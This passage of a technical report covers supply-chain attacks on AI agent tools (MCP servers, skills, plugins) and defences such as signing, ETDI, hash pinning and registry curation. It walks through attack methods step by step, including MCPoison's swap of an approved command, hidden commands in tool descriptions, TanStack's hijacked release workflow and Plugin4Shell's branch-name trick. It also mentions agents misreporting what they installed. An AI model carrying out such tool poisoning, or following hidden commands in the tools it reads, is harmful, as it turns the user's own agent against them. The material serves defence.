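The number of victims is unknown. The directory's counters for the whole family totaled more than 1.7 million installations by the time of the removal, but Zenity stresses that this is not the number of users. Several of the skills had counts near 300,000 each, which could mean that many people installed the entire family at once and were each counted several times. An installation also did not infect anyone until an agent followed the setup guide or the user ran the altered software.

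Outside evidence supports the campaign's existence more strongly than its size. The same attacker published two packages on PyPI that sent stolen data to the same address. Amazon's package scanner and an independent researcher caught one in under two hours, and the researcher caught the other within an hour. Both are listed in the public malware database. The harmful skills, by contrast, stayed online for 22 days. Over the years, PyPI has attracted people and programs that inspect every new upload, while skill directories are only beginning to attract them.

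### What a package update leaves behind

Malicious updates are an old problem in package registries, but they leave evidence. Each update is a numbered file, and everyone who downloads version 1.0.16 of a package normally receives the same one. A researcher can compare it with version 1.0.15 and find the added line. Koi could identify the exact line in `postmark-mcp` this way. Other people still had copies even after the author deleted the package.

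A public GitHub repository also records every edit to a skill, so Zenity could date the harmful setup guide to 11 July. AIR's linked page left no such record. Anyone who opened it before the swap found real documentation, and the only evidence of that today is whatever visitors or web archives saved.

A remote server leaves the least evidence of a change. It sends its tool definitions in reply to a request, gives them no version number that others can look up, and can replace them a minute later. A dishonest provider could also send clean definitions to known reviewers and a poisoned one to a single company. A difference between two customers' definitions would not prove tampering, because a server may legitimately offer different tools to users with different permissions.

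*ChainWatch* (2026), a proposal for detecting attacks that unfold over several steps, notes that the protocol specification does not require anyone to log tool calls. An organisation that suspects a rug pull can investigate only if its own host stored the tool definitions and calls at the time. ETDI, a proposal for signed and versioned tool definitions, would give remote tools a version history more like a software package's.

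### The case for quick, silent updates

Freezing every tool in its approved state would block harmful updates, but it would also leave existing flaws unrepaired. Kraishan estimates, after correcting for false alarms, that about 7.6% of the servers scanned have a serious security weakness. *MCP-38* cites a critical 2025 flaw in `mcp-remote`, a package that connects hosts to remote servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer and affected hundreds of thousands of developer environments. Anyone who had frozen the package stayed exposed until they approved the repair. Cursor also delivered the fix for its own approval problem as an update.

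Fast updates matter most when attackers already know about a flaw. The provider of a remote server can repair the flaw for every customer at once. If each repair needed new approval, customers who ignored the prompt for weeks would stay vulnerable for those weeks.

Frequent prompts are also a burden, which Ameur and colleagues measured by counting how often different rules would have triggered new approval requests in their sample of releases.

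| Rule for asking again about an existing tool | Requests for approval |
|---|---|
| Any change to the definition, including the description | 2,004 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| Only changes that might let the agent do something new | 645 |

Third-party servers accounted for 1,895 of the 2,004 requests, an average of about eight changed tools per update. The official reference servers averaged about one changed tool every three updates. OpenAI's argument about approval fatigue is therefore weak for project settings, which seldom change, but much stronger for the tool definitions of popular servers. A host could combine all of an update's changes in one dialog, though someone would still have to read them.

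The rule in the table that requires the least effort does so partly because it ignores descriptions. If a provider rewrites a description and leaves the schema alone, the host accepts the new text without asking for approval, and that text could contain commands to the model. Ameur and colleagues exclude such attacks from their method's scope. In their sample, 807 changes affected the description but not the input schema. Most were presumably harmless, but a host would have to examine changes of this kind to catch tool poisoning.

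If tool definitions are held stable but code can change freely, updates that alter only the code would arrive without a prompt. These include many security repairs, but they would also have included the backdoor in `postmark-mcp`.

A short delay before accepting new package versions gives other people time to find problems. A one-day delay would have avoided both malicious PyPI packages in the Paperclip campaign, but not `postmark-mcp`, whose entry in the malware database appeared nine days after the harmful version, or the cloned skills, which would have required a 22-day delay. Delay also postpones real fixes, so an organisation that waits needs a way to let urgent ones through.

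With a remote server, the user cannot delay an update, because the provider has already replaced the old code. A host can keep showing the model the old definition, but calls will still run whatever code the provider has installed. The user can only accept the change or disconnect the server.

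## Signing and proof of who published a tool

Several attacks described so far relied on a false belief about where a tool came from. The author of `postmark-mcp` posed as Postmark, and the attacker who cloned Paperclip's skills posed as Paperclip. A digital signature lets software check who issued a file and whether anyone has altered it since.

To sign files, a provider creates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key $sk$ secret and publishes the public key $pk$. Software reduces the file $m$ to a hash $H(m)$, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. It then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature $\sigma$:

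$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(sk, H(m)), \qquad \text{Verify}(pk, H(m), \sigma) \in \{\text{accept}, \text{reject}\}$$

Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can create one that passes. Suppose the provider of the tide-table tool signs its definition, and someone then intercepts it and adds a command to copy the user's emails. The check fails because the added command changes the hash. It would pass if the provider had added the command before signing.

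An attacker can also sign a tool with its own key, and that signature is just as valid. Whoever checks the signature therefore has to know whose key it is, and most practical difficulties with signing come from this requirement.

### Four things a provider can sign

| Signed item | What a valid signature shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Package | The file is the one the signer released | The signer released a harmful file |
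| Tool definition | The model reads the text the signer issued | The text contains hidden commands, or the code does something else |
| Server's identity | The host has reached the holder of a certain key or web domain | The holder is dishonest, or is not the company the user had in mind |
| Build record | A certain build process made the package from certain source code | The source is malicious, or an attacker is inside the build process |

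Remote servers already prove part of their identity, because an HTTPS connection shows that the host has reached a particular web domain.

Either a package's author or the registry that distributes it can sign the package. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* that signing by the registry is easier for authors but cannot reveal changes made inside the registry. According to Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, npm signs every release with its own key. A malicious package on npm therefore also has a valid npm signature.

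### Signatures that nobody could check

For years, authors who signed packages mostly used PGP, in which each person keeps a long-lived private key and publishes the matching public key. Schorlemmer and colleagues measured how many files had signatures in 2023 and how many of those signatures were valid. PyPI and Maven Central, the main registry for Java, used PGP. Docker Hub had its own signing tool for container images (packaged programs), and Hugging Face let authors sign individual changes to AI models.

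| Registry | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Discouraged, then removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | No position | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Problems with public keys caused more than 99% of the failures on Maven Central and PyPI. Keys had expired, their owners had revoked them, or the researchers could not find them on any of four key servers. The count is somewhat strict because it includes keys that were valid when the author signed but had expired by the time of the study. Docker Hub had a perfect score because its tool does not let anyone upload a bad signature.

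Neither well-known attacks such as SolarWinds nor new government standards visibly changed how often people signed, whereas registry policy had a large effect. A tool registry that required signatures would probably get them, but many would be useless without software that handles the keys.

### Signing without a long-lived key

Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes the need for a long-lived signing key. A project's build runs on a hosting service such as GitHub Actions, which gives the build a short-lived token identifying its repository and workflow (automated script). Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity. The build signs the package with the temporary key and then discards the key. A public log records the signature, so anyone can check later that the certificate was valid when the package was signed.

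npm has used Sigstore since 2023 for provenance, a signed record of the repository and workflow that produced a package. PyPI added a similar record, called an attestation, in 2024. It links each file to a repository, a workflow and the exact version of the source code, and PyPI (2024) rejects any attestation that fails verification at upload. Both registries also support trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from a workflow the project has named, with no password or stored token. According to Sigstore, projects that combine trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub workflow produce attestations by default.

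Adoption is now far higher than it was for PGP. In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included an attestation, and more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, according to PyPI (2025). On npm, Santos-Grueiro found provenance on 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones in data up to September 2026. These samples included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, so the share among all npm packages is probably lower. In similar samples from other registries, Sigstore signatures covered only 5.9% of releases on RubyGems and 0.1% on Maven Central.

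A signature on a file does not show that the file is current, so an attacker who controls a download server could keep offering an old, validly signed version with a known flaw. The Update Framework has the registry sign lists of its current files, with expiry dates, so that a client rejects an outdated list. Different keys protect different lists, and the most important keys stay offline, so someone who steals one key cannot forge everything. Docker Hub's signing tool uses this design. Python's developers accepted a plan for it on PyPI in 2020, but PyPI's review of 2025 does not mention it among that year's security features.

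Version rollback could also work against agent tools. Acharya and Gupta list it as a threat to MCP, but none of the three benchmarks they compared includes a test for it.

### Valid provenance on 84 malicious releases

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious releases of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of libraries for building web applications. All 84 releases had valid provenance. SLSA (2026) describes how the attackers got the project's own release workflow to generate it.

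1. They proposed a change to TanStack's code from their own copy of the project. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the main project's access.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that several workflows shared.
3. The real release workflow later loaded those files. The attackers' code then read the workflow's identity token from memory and used it to publish the packages.

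The provenance listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages. The record was accurate, but the attackers' code was running inside the process it described.

The SLSA standard defines levels of build security. npm's provenance meets Level 2, which requires a hosted build and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires that builds cannot influence one another or reach the signing credentials. The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 build service would have blocked this attack, which follows from the rule against shared caches. It also concedes that the standard does not cover the misconfigured workflow that let the attackers in.

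Both release runs had ended with the status "failure", so an alert about packages published from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. TanStack learned of it from outside researchers, according to InfoQ (2026). Attackers have used this method elsewhere too. In npm malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers. Attackers could distribute a harmful local MCP server through npm in the same way.

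### ETDI: signed and versioned tool definitions

Package signatures cover code, but a remote server sends the host only its tool definitions. *ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface; Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes signing these definitions.

1. The provider creates a key pair. Hosts receive the public key with their own software, from a trusted directory or through a certificate system.
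2. The provider writes a definition that includes a version number and the permissions the tool needs, along with the usual name, description and schema. It signs the whole text.
3. The host's client checks the signature before the user or the model sees the tool. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, show a warning or block calls to it.
4. The first time a valid tool appears, the client asks the user to approve it. It then stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
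5. At each later encounter, the client compares the new definition with the stored record. A higher version number requires fresh approval. The provider has to issue a new version whenever the permissions or schema change, so those changes require fresh approval too.

If version 1.0 of the tide-table tool needs only internet access and version 1.1 also requires permission to read files, the user sees a new permission request before the agent can use version 1.1.

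The client also asks the user for approval again when a tool's text has changed but its version number has not. Bhatt and colleagues' sample code logs this as tampering. The client has verified the signature by then, so the altered text must come from the provider or from someone who stole its key. Because of approval fatigue, refusing the tool would be safer than asking the user.

In a second variant, an identity provider (a service that vouches for accounts) issues a signed token for each version of a tool. It can revoke the token if the tool turns out to be harmful.

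Bhatt and colleagues present ETDI as a defence against tool poisoning, by which they mean passing off a tool as someone else's. ETDI helps against that. The term usually refers to hidden commands in a tool's description, and ETDI helps against those only if someone other than the provider inserted them.

ETDI's protection against rug pulls is also incomplete. In the paper's example, a wallpaper tool's provider secretly changes the code to upload the user's financial documents but keeps the version number at 1.0. If the definition also stays the same, the client can't detect the change. ETDI allows the definition to include a hash of the server's formal interface description, but the code can change while the interface stays the same. The declared permissions would stop the upload only if the host or operating system enforced them.

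The paper reports no tests of ETDI against attacks. It points to demonstration code. A separate PyPI package, *Model Context Protocol Python SDK with ETDI Security*, implements the scheme.

### Signed agent cards and proposals for MCP

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents hand tasks to other agents, has gone further than MCP on signing. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file listing what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. Under version 1.0, a provider may sign the card, and clients should verify any signature they find, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*.

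Two copies of a card can contain the same data but have different hashes because their spacing or field order differs. The signer therefore converts the card to a standard layout before signing it, and the client does the same before checking the signature. The signature identifies the key and can include a web address for fetching it, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. A client has to limit which addresses it accepts, because an attacker who replaces the card can also replace the address.

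AG2, one of the agent frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, supports signed cards. According to its *Card Signing* documentation, without a signature, someone who alters a card could redirect calls to another server or remove a login requirement. Developers have to turn on signing and signature checking separately.

MCP does not appear to have adopted a signing rule as of late 2026. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCPThreatHive*, noted in April that MCP did not require signatures on tool definitions. In March, Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, had proposed adding a layer that signs both tool definitions and individual messages. Sharif submitted a revised version in August, after the protocol's July revision. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and submission does not imply the organisation's approval.

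| Scheme | Status |
|---|---|
| npm provenance and PyPI attestations | In wide use, voluntary |
| PGP signatures on Maven Central | In use, mandatory |
| Signed agent cards in A2A | Part of the standard and its software kits, optional |
| ETDI | A paper with working code, outside the MCP standard |
| MCPS | An individual draft |
| Signed tool definitions in Assay, a security tool for MCP | Local keys work; as of February 2026, the Sigstore version was still pending, according to Assay's *ADR-011* (2026) |

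### Signing against each attack

| Attack | Does a valid signature help? |
|---|---|
| Promotional or machine-optimised descriptions | No, because the provider signs its own persuasive text |
| Tool poisoning or shadowing by the provider | No, for the same reason |
| Tool poisoning by someone who alters the definition on its way to the host | Yes |
| Name squatting | Only if the host knows which signer to expect |
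| Release from a stolen registry account | Yes, if the host requires proof from the project's usual build process and the attacker cannot use or replace that process |
| Release through a hijacked build process | No |
| Rug pull through a new definition | Not alone, because the provider can sign the new text too |
| Rug pull through changed code on a remote server | No, because the signature covers only the definition |

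Signing often does not help against name squatting, even though this is the case where it seems most useful. The publisher of `postmark-mcp` could have signed every version, including the harmful one, with a valid key. A signature would have exposed the impersonation only to someone who knew Postmark's real key or repository and checked the package against it. A first-time user usually knows neither, and an attacker can register a lookalike publisher as easily as a lookalike package.

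A signature on a tool's definition cannot prove which program a remote server runs when an agent calls the tool. The provider of a currency converter can sign an accurate description and still store every amount that users enter.

### The case for signing

A signature is useful as evidence even when the signed tool is harmful. If a remote server sends a poisoned definition to a single customer and that customer's host stores the signed text, the provider can deny sending it only by claiming that someone stole its key. Signed build records, or attestations, also help investigators. According to Martin-Jones's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, they let responders audit what had happened after attackers compromised the Python project Ultralytics in 2024.

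Revoking a signer's key could block tools that people have already installed. A host that checked a list of revoked signers each time it started a server could have stopped the leftover copies of `postmark-mcp`, if someone had put the author's key on the list.

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) argues that signatures also protect files delivered through mirrors, company proxies or offline transfers, because the proof stays with the file.

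A missing signature can also be a warning. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has offered a setting that rejects a release with weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. In March 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular library for web requests. The setting would have blocked both, because they didn't come from the project's trusted publisher, as earlier versions had.

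Santos-Grueiro applied the rule to 12 past attacks in which the attackers used stolen credentials. The rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases, all in the five attacks on packages with earlier proof. But the attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of the 17 by adding their own proof, because the rule checks how strong the evidence is, not whose it is. Provenance from a repository the attacker controlled would often have been enough.

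The setting also blocks legitimate releases. It stopped pnpm from installing the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages. In 14 of those cases, the cause was a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

### Why the host should check signatures

Ordinary software can check a signature reliably because the check is an exact calculation, whereas a language model may get it wrong or claim that it succeeded without doing it. The check also has to happen before the tool's definition enters the model's context, because commands hidden in it can take effect from then on. The host is the last point at which software can stop a tool call, as Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) note in *MCP-DPT*. They found that existing defences for MCP concentrate on individual tools and leave gaps in the host.

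A host needs rules about which signers to accept and what to do with unsigned tools. Rejecting every unsigned definition would disable nearly all MCP servers today, so a host might require signatures only for tools that handle payments, email or private files.

A signature check needs a rule for how closely a new release's signer must match the previous one. Sigstore certificates name the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag (a label for one version of the code). When Santos-Grueiro compared this full identity between releases, 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases triggered an alert, largely because the branch or tag had changed. Ignoring the branch or tag lowered the share to 13.9%.

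A claim such as "signed and verified by Microsoft" inside a tool's description proves nothing, because any provider can type it. Bhatt and colleagues make the same point about words like "official" and "secure". Such claims can still influence the model, as appeals to authority did with GPT-5.4-mini in Wang's experiments.

If the model needs the name of a tool's signer, the host can supply it in a separate field that providers cannot edit. The field should contain only the signer's identity, because a word like "verified" might lead the model to follow any instructions in the tool's description.

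## Pinning a tool to the version that was approved

A signature alone cannot keep a tool from changing after approval, because a provider can sign a harmful update as easily as the harmless version before it. Pinning is meant to prevent such changes by having the host record exactly what the user approved, usually as a hash, and refuse anything that doesn't match, whoever sent it.

### Hashing a tool definition

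SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same number, and no practical method is publicly known for finding a second text with the same hash. A host can therefore compare the hashes of two tool definitions instead of their full text.

Before hashing a definition, the host has to put it into a fixed form, as signers do with agent cards, so that a harmless difference in spacing or field order does not change the hash. A simple fixed form sorts the fields alphabetically and removes the spaces between them. The tide-table definition then looks like this:

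```json
{"annotations":{"readOnlyHint":true},"description":"Lists high and low tides at a European port on one date.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"date":{"description":"Day as YYYY-MM-DD","type":"string"},"port":{"description":"Port, e.g. Brest","type":"string"}},"required":["port","date"],"type":"object"},"name":"tide_times","title":"Tide Tables"}
```

Let $C(d)$ be the fixed form of a definition $d$, and $H$ the hash function. When the user approves the definition $d_0$, the host stores

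$$h_0 = H(C(d_0))$$

After that, the host accepts a definition $d$ from the server only if $H(C(d)) = h_0$. The hashes in the table are invented and show only the first eight characters.

| What the server sends | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The definition the user is approving | `7c1e09b4` | The host stores the hash |
| The same definition with the fields in another order | `7c1e09b4` | Accepted |
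| "on one date" changed to "on any date" | `e05d83fa` | Refused |
| A hidden command added to the explanation of `port` | `41b8d6c2` | Refused |

The third change is probably a legitimate improvement and the fourth is an attack, but you can't tell them apart from the hashes. To show the user what changed, the host has to keep the old text as well as its hash.

A fixed form can also remove too much. If a host deleted invisible characters before hashing but passed the original text to the model, a provider could add a command in invisible characters without changing the hash. The host should hash everything the model will read.

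The hash therefore has to cover the tool's name, title, description, annotations and whole parameter schema, including the explanation of each parameter. The title matters because users may rely on it. Annotations can contain hidden commands too, and a host that relies on them might stop asking for confirmation if a tool's label changed to "only reads data". If the host first shows the model a description of the whole server, as OpenAI's tool search does, that text needs its own hash.

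Hashing each tool separately lets the host identify which one changed. A new tool on an approved server still needs its own approval, since its description could change how the agent uses the other tools.

### Package versions, commits, images and live definitions

People use the word "pinned" for several arrangements that fix different things.

| Pin | What the user records | What can still change |
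|---|---|---|
| Package version | A name and a version number | Other packages that it downloads |
| Package file | A version number and the file's hash | Other packages that it downloads |
| Git commit | A 40-character hash that identifies one snapshot of a repository | Anything the code downloads when it is installed or run |
| Container image | The hash of a packaged program and most of the software it needs | Outside services that the program contacts |
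| Live definition | The hash of the definition a server sent | The code behind the tool |

Pinning a tool by version number relies on the registry to keep anyone from replacing the file behind that number. Similarly, a publisher can usually move a container image's tag, such as `1.4`, to a different image. Pinning by hash removes this dependence on the registry. In *github-copilot-cli*, Horstman updated a package file that pins GitHub's command-line agent by both version and hash. The file lists a separate SHA-256 hash for each type of computer, because each type downloads a different program. The update changed the version from 1.0.9 to 1.0.12 and replaced the hashes.

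Programmers also pin the other packages with a lockfile, which records the exact version of everything a project depends on, normally with hashes.

### Scanners, lockfiles and stored copies

Some organisations check live definitions with their own scripts. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a script that requests each server's tool list every morning and compares each tool's SHA-256 hash with an approved one. It reports new, changed and removed tools, and it caught a simulated rug pull. It covers 42 tools on four servers. Five other remote servers require a login before they send their tool lists, so the script can check them only during a logged-in session.

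The script sends an alert but leaves the tool available, because the designers preferred extra alerts to blocking a server by mistake. A definition that changes just after the morning check could reach an agent for almost a day before anyone is alerted. The script also requests its own copy of the list, so a malicious server could send the agent a different one. A host can avoid both problems by checking each definition just before giving it to the model.

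*Your AI Agent's Plugins Are Not Verified. Seal Fixes That* proposes a lockfile for plugins, which can bundle skills, MCP servers and other code. It is modelled on the lockfiles of npm and Go. After someone reviews a plugin, the lockfile, `seal.json`, records the SHA-256 hash of every file in the plugin. Before loading the plugin, the agent hashes the files again and either warns the user or stops if anyone has changed, added or removed one. A team can store `seal.json` with its code, so everyone checks against the same reviewed version. Seal needs no signing keys, but an agent's developer has to build in the check. The proposal describes a separate command-line tool as still in progress.

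GitHub's agents offer some control over plugin versions. Copilot CLI, the command-line agent, lets a plugin's settings specify an exact commit, according to the release notes in *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0*. The Copilot app shows each installed plugin's version and lets users update plugins individually, as GitHub (2026) announced in August. This helps users decide when to update, but the displayed version number doesn't confirm which code is installed.

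A stricter design stores the reviewed definition and shows the model that copy until someone approves a new one. The model therefore never reads an unapproved description, and harmless wording changes do not interrupt the user. But if the provider has changed the tool's inputs, calls based on the old copy may fail. Copilot CLI stores snapshots of MCP tools, according to Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), but the notes from late November describe them as a cache that users can switch off, not as reviewed copies.

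### MCPoison and approval by name

A host can ask for approval without recording what the user approved. Cursor had this problem until July 2025 because it tied each approval to a server's name. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) calls the flaw MCPoison and describes an attack through a shared repository's project file, which lists MCP servers and the commands that start them.

1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints a line of text.
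2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees the request and approves it.
3. The attacker keeps the entry's name and replaces the command.
4. Cursor runs the new command without asking, and does so again every time the colleague opens the project.

In the demonstration, the new command gave the researchers remote control of the victim's computer. The flaw affected versions up to 1.2.4, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability record, and had a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. The attacker needed permission to edit the shared repository or access to the victim's machine, which limited who could exploit the flaw. Tenable, a security company, says no one exploited it before the disclosure.

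Cursor accepted that this was a vulnerability, confirming in an advisory quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) that changing an already trusted file could give an attacker lasting control. Version 1.3 fixed the problem, but its release notes did not mention it. Charikov and colleagues tested that version and found that any edit to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval request. Comparing entries in a fixed form would avoid requests for spaces that have no effect, but a command that can run any program justifies a stricter check than a tide-table description does.

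Copilot CLI had a related bug until November 2026. If an MCP server had the same name as one of Copilot's built-in permission types, approving the server's tools also approved Copilot's own requests of that type, which could include shell commands. In both products, the host looked up an approval by a name that an attacker could choose. Storing a hash of the approved command under the entry's name would have prevented the MCPoison attack. Fixing the Copilot bug instead required keeping approvals for servers separate from those for built-in actions.

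### Plugin4Shell and the missing comparison

Agents can also have the right hash and never check anything against it. Many plugin marketplaces are catalogue files that list where to download each plugin and which Git commit someone has reviewed. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI could install code that differed from the commit listed in the catalogue.

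The agents requested the pinned commit from Git but did not verify that Git had checked out that commit. Git allows a branch, a named line of development, to have the same name as a commit's hash. If a branch and a commit match in this way, the command the agents used selects the branch (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore put other code on such a branch, and the agent would install it and report that it had installed the pinned commit. Gemini CLI first fetched the right commit, but a branch with a different misleading name could replace it at the next step.

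The attack did not require breaking the hash function, and it worked on plugins that people had already installed. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a user could receive the replacement without clicking anything.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' public pages on 27 September.

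| Agent | Response reported by AIR | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix in version 2.1.179 on 17 June | The release exists, but its notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | AIR verified the fix in version 0.146.0 on 12 August | OpenAI's list of changes includes a check of plugin commits |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix | No matching entry in its list of changes |
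| Gemini CLI | Google said on 4 August that it would not patch a product it was retiring | Google had moved consumer users to another product in June |

The evidence is strongest for Codex, because OpenAI's own records describe a fix that matches the flaw. For Claude Code, the public evidence depends on AIR's report of what Anthropic confirmed. As of mid-September, none of the companies had published a security advisory. GitHub told users in its documentation that changes to a branch could not affect a pinned Copilot plugin, but the attack defeated that protection.

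AIR described millions of agents as vulnerable, but an attacker had to control the repository of a plugin the victim used. AIR also says the branch-name version of the attack does not work on GitHub, which rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the plugin had to be hosted on a service that allowed them. Taking over a repository is still realistic, since AIR reports that this had already happened to 925 skills in use. AIR sells a plugin marketplace that it says was unaffected.

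The flaw can be fixed with a short check in the agent, which has to identify the commit on disk and stop if it differs from the pin. Marketplaces could not fully fix it, because the mistake happened on the user's computer after the marketplace had supplied the correct hash. A Seal lockfile made from the reviewed files would also have exposed the replacement, because Seal hashes the files themselves. But a lockfile created after the agent installed the wrong code would have recorded that code as approved.

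### The first version and what the hash leaves out

Trust on first use means accepting the first version and checking only for later changes. It works well if the first version is harmless, but if a description already contains a hidden command when the user approves it, pinning preserves the command. Alfred and Bob acknowledge this limit in their script, as does the Seal proposal in its design.

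Comparing the first hash with the one other customers approved can help, although a mismatch may only reflect different permissions. A match shows only that everyone received the same text, so someone still has to read it.

Pinning a tool's definition does not stop a remote server from changing its behaviour, and neither does a signature. A customer could send the same test requests every week, as Chen and colleagues did, but the provider might recognise the tests or change only what happens to the data afterwards. With a local server, the user can also pin the code, which would have protected anyone who pinned a version of `postmark-mcp` from before the backdoor was added.

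A hash also doesn't cover anything a tool downloads later. The files of AIR's `brand-landingpage` skill would have passed every check even after the web page they pointed to changed. Copying the page into the skill would let the hash cover it, but someone would have to update the copy by hand. An agent could also refuse instructions from any page outside the pinned files, although this would stop some skills from working.

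Even when pinning works perfectly, a tool keeps its known flaws until someone updates the pin. Agents can cause a similar problem when nobody has deliberately pinned anything. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install abandoned servers they know from their training data, and that high-severity flaws in these servers remain unfixed. An organisation that pins its tools needs someone to watch for security fixes and test them promptly.

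### How many alerts honest updates cause

Whether users will tolerate pinning depends largely on how often honest providers change their tools. In Ameur and colleagues' data on package releases, third-party servers changed about eight existing tools per update, while official reference servers changed about one tool every three updates. At those rates, a user with six servers, each updated twice a month, would see roughly 96 tool changes a month if all six were third-party and roughly four if all six were official reference servers.

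| | Six third-party servers | Six official reference servers |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per month | 12 | 12 |
| Changed definitions per month | 96 | 4 |

A user could reasonably read four changes a month, but probably not 96. Suppose also that one changed definition in 1,000 is malicious, a figure chosen for illustration. The user of the third-party servers would then approve about 1,000 harmless changes for each malicious one, over roughly ten months. Combining the changes from each update into one dialog would reduce the number of approvals to about 125, but the user would still have to read eight changes in each.

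Pinning entries in the official registry would cause far fewer alerts, about one or two in three months for six typical servers. But it would miss changes to the tool definitions, because the entries do not contain them.

Approval fatigue is plausible at 96 requests a month, but there is little evidence about how users of agents respond to such requests. Alfred and Bob report no false alarms when their script searched the 42 tools for malicious text, but they don't report how often legitimate updates set off the separate check for changes. That rate would be more useful for judging whether people could keep using the check.

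The quality of approval requests matters as well as their number. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes how a single keypress in Claude Code's trust dialog could let a downloaded project run code outside any sandbox. Until late November 2026, Copilot CLI's approval requests in some connected editors showed a description of a shell command instead of the command, so someone who read every request carefully could still approve the wrong command.

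Hosts can reduce the burden by asking the user only when the answer requires a person's judgement. Copilot CLI, for example, can now skip the confirmation when it stops a process it started. A host could accept a change to a pinned definition without asking if the change only narrows the allowed inputs and leaves the text the same, and show any other change with the altered words marked. It could also withhold only the changed tool, so that the user can keep using the rest of the server without approving the change.

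In a company, an administrator can review each change once for everyone, so the other employees would see no requests. Reading 96 changes a month is manageable for someone whose job includes it, and that person would also be more likely to remember what a tool's description used to say. Individual users have no such reviewer, so a registry or a host would have to do most of the reading for them.

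## Registry curation and automated scanning

The official MCP Registry's maintainers verify who controls a server's name, but they leave most other decisions about what to list, rank, label and remove to other directories. At the end of November 2026, almost fifteen months after the registry's launch, the Model Context Protocol project still described it as a preview and warned that its data might be reset.

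### How a publisher proves control of a name

Each server's name begins with a namespace. A publisher can use a namespace only after proving control of the matching GitHub account or web domain.

A publisher who logs in through GitHub can publish names that start with `io.github.` and their username. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its name. Previously, any member could do so, and could therefore overwrite the organisation's servers.

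To prove control of a domain, the publisher creates a pair of keys and puts the public key either in the domain's DNS records, which are public settings that only the domain's owner can change, or in a file at a fixed address on the website. At login, the publisher's software signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. The owner of `example.com` can then publish under names that start with `com.example`.

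According to Model Context Protocol's *Package Types*, the registry also checks that a local server's npm package contains the server's registry name. An attacker therefore can't list Microsoft's package under the attacker's own name. If a listing includes a hash of the package file, the registry does not verify it. For remote servers, however, several publishers may list the same web address, and Model Context Protocol warns users not to treat a shared address as a sign of ownership or endorsement.

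These checks connect a name to an account, but the account may not belong to the company a user has in mind. Anyone who registers the GitHub account `tide-tables-official` can publish `io.github.tide-tables-official/tide-times`. The registry's terms of service forbid listings that falsely imply an affiliation, but someone has to notice the listing and report it. The registry has announced no rule against names nearly identical to existing ones. Model Context Protocol lists stricter rate limits, AI-based spam detection and community reports as measures under consideration, but not a check for similar names.

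### What stays fixed and what maintainers remove

According to Model Context Protocol, nobody can edit the version number or other metadata of a published version of a listing. Any change requires a new version, and publishers can't currently unpublish a server. The registry therefore keeps a history of each listing. But Kraishan's census of the registry found that the listings contain no tool definitions, so this history doesn't cover the text that the model reads.

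Under the registry's permissive moderation policy, maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. Spam includes a single server submitted under several names, and a description full of marketing copy attached to an unrelated program. Maintainers do not remove servers that are low-quality, have security flaws or do the same thing as others. A working tool with a boastful description can therefore stay. Model Context Protocol advises users in the policy to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Vaquill AI, a company with a server in the registry, described the same rules in October 2026.

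When maintainers remove a server, they change its status to "deleted", but its metadata usually remains available to software that queries the registry. Directories that copy the registry then have to remove the server themselves. The Model Context Protocol project expects them to fetch new data about once an hour.

The official registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the directories that copy its data. Only those directories can scan remote servers. Hosts are also supposed to get their listings from the directories, not from the official registry.

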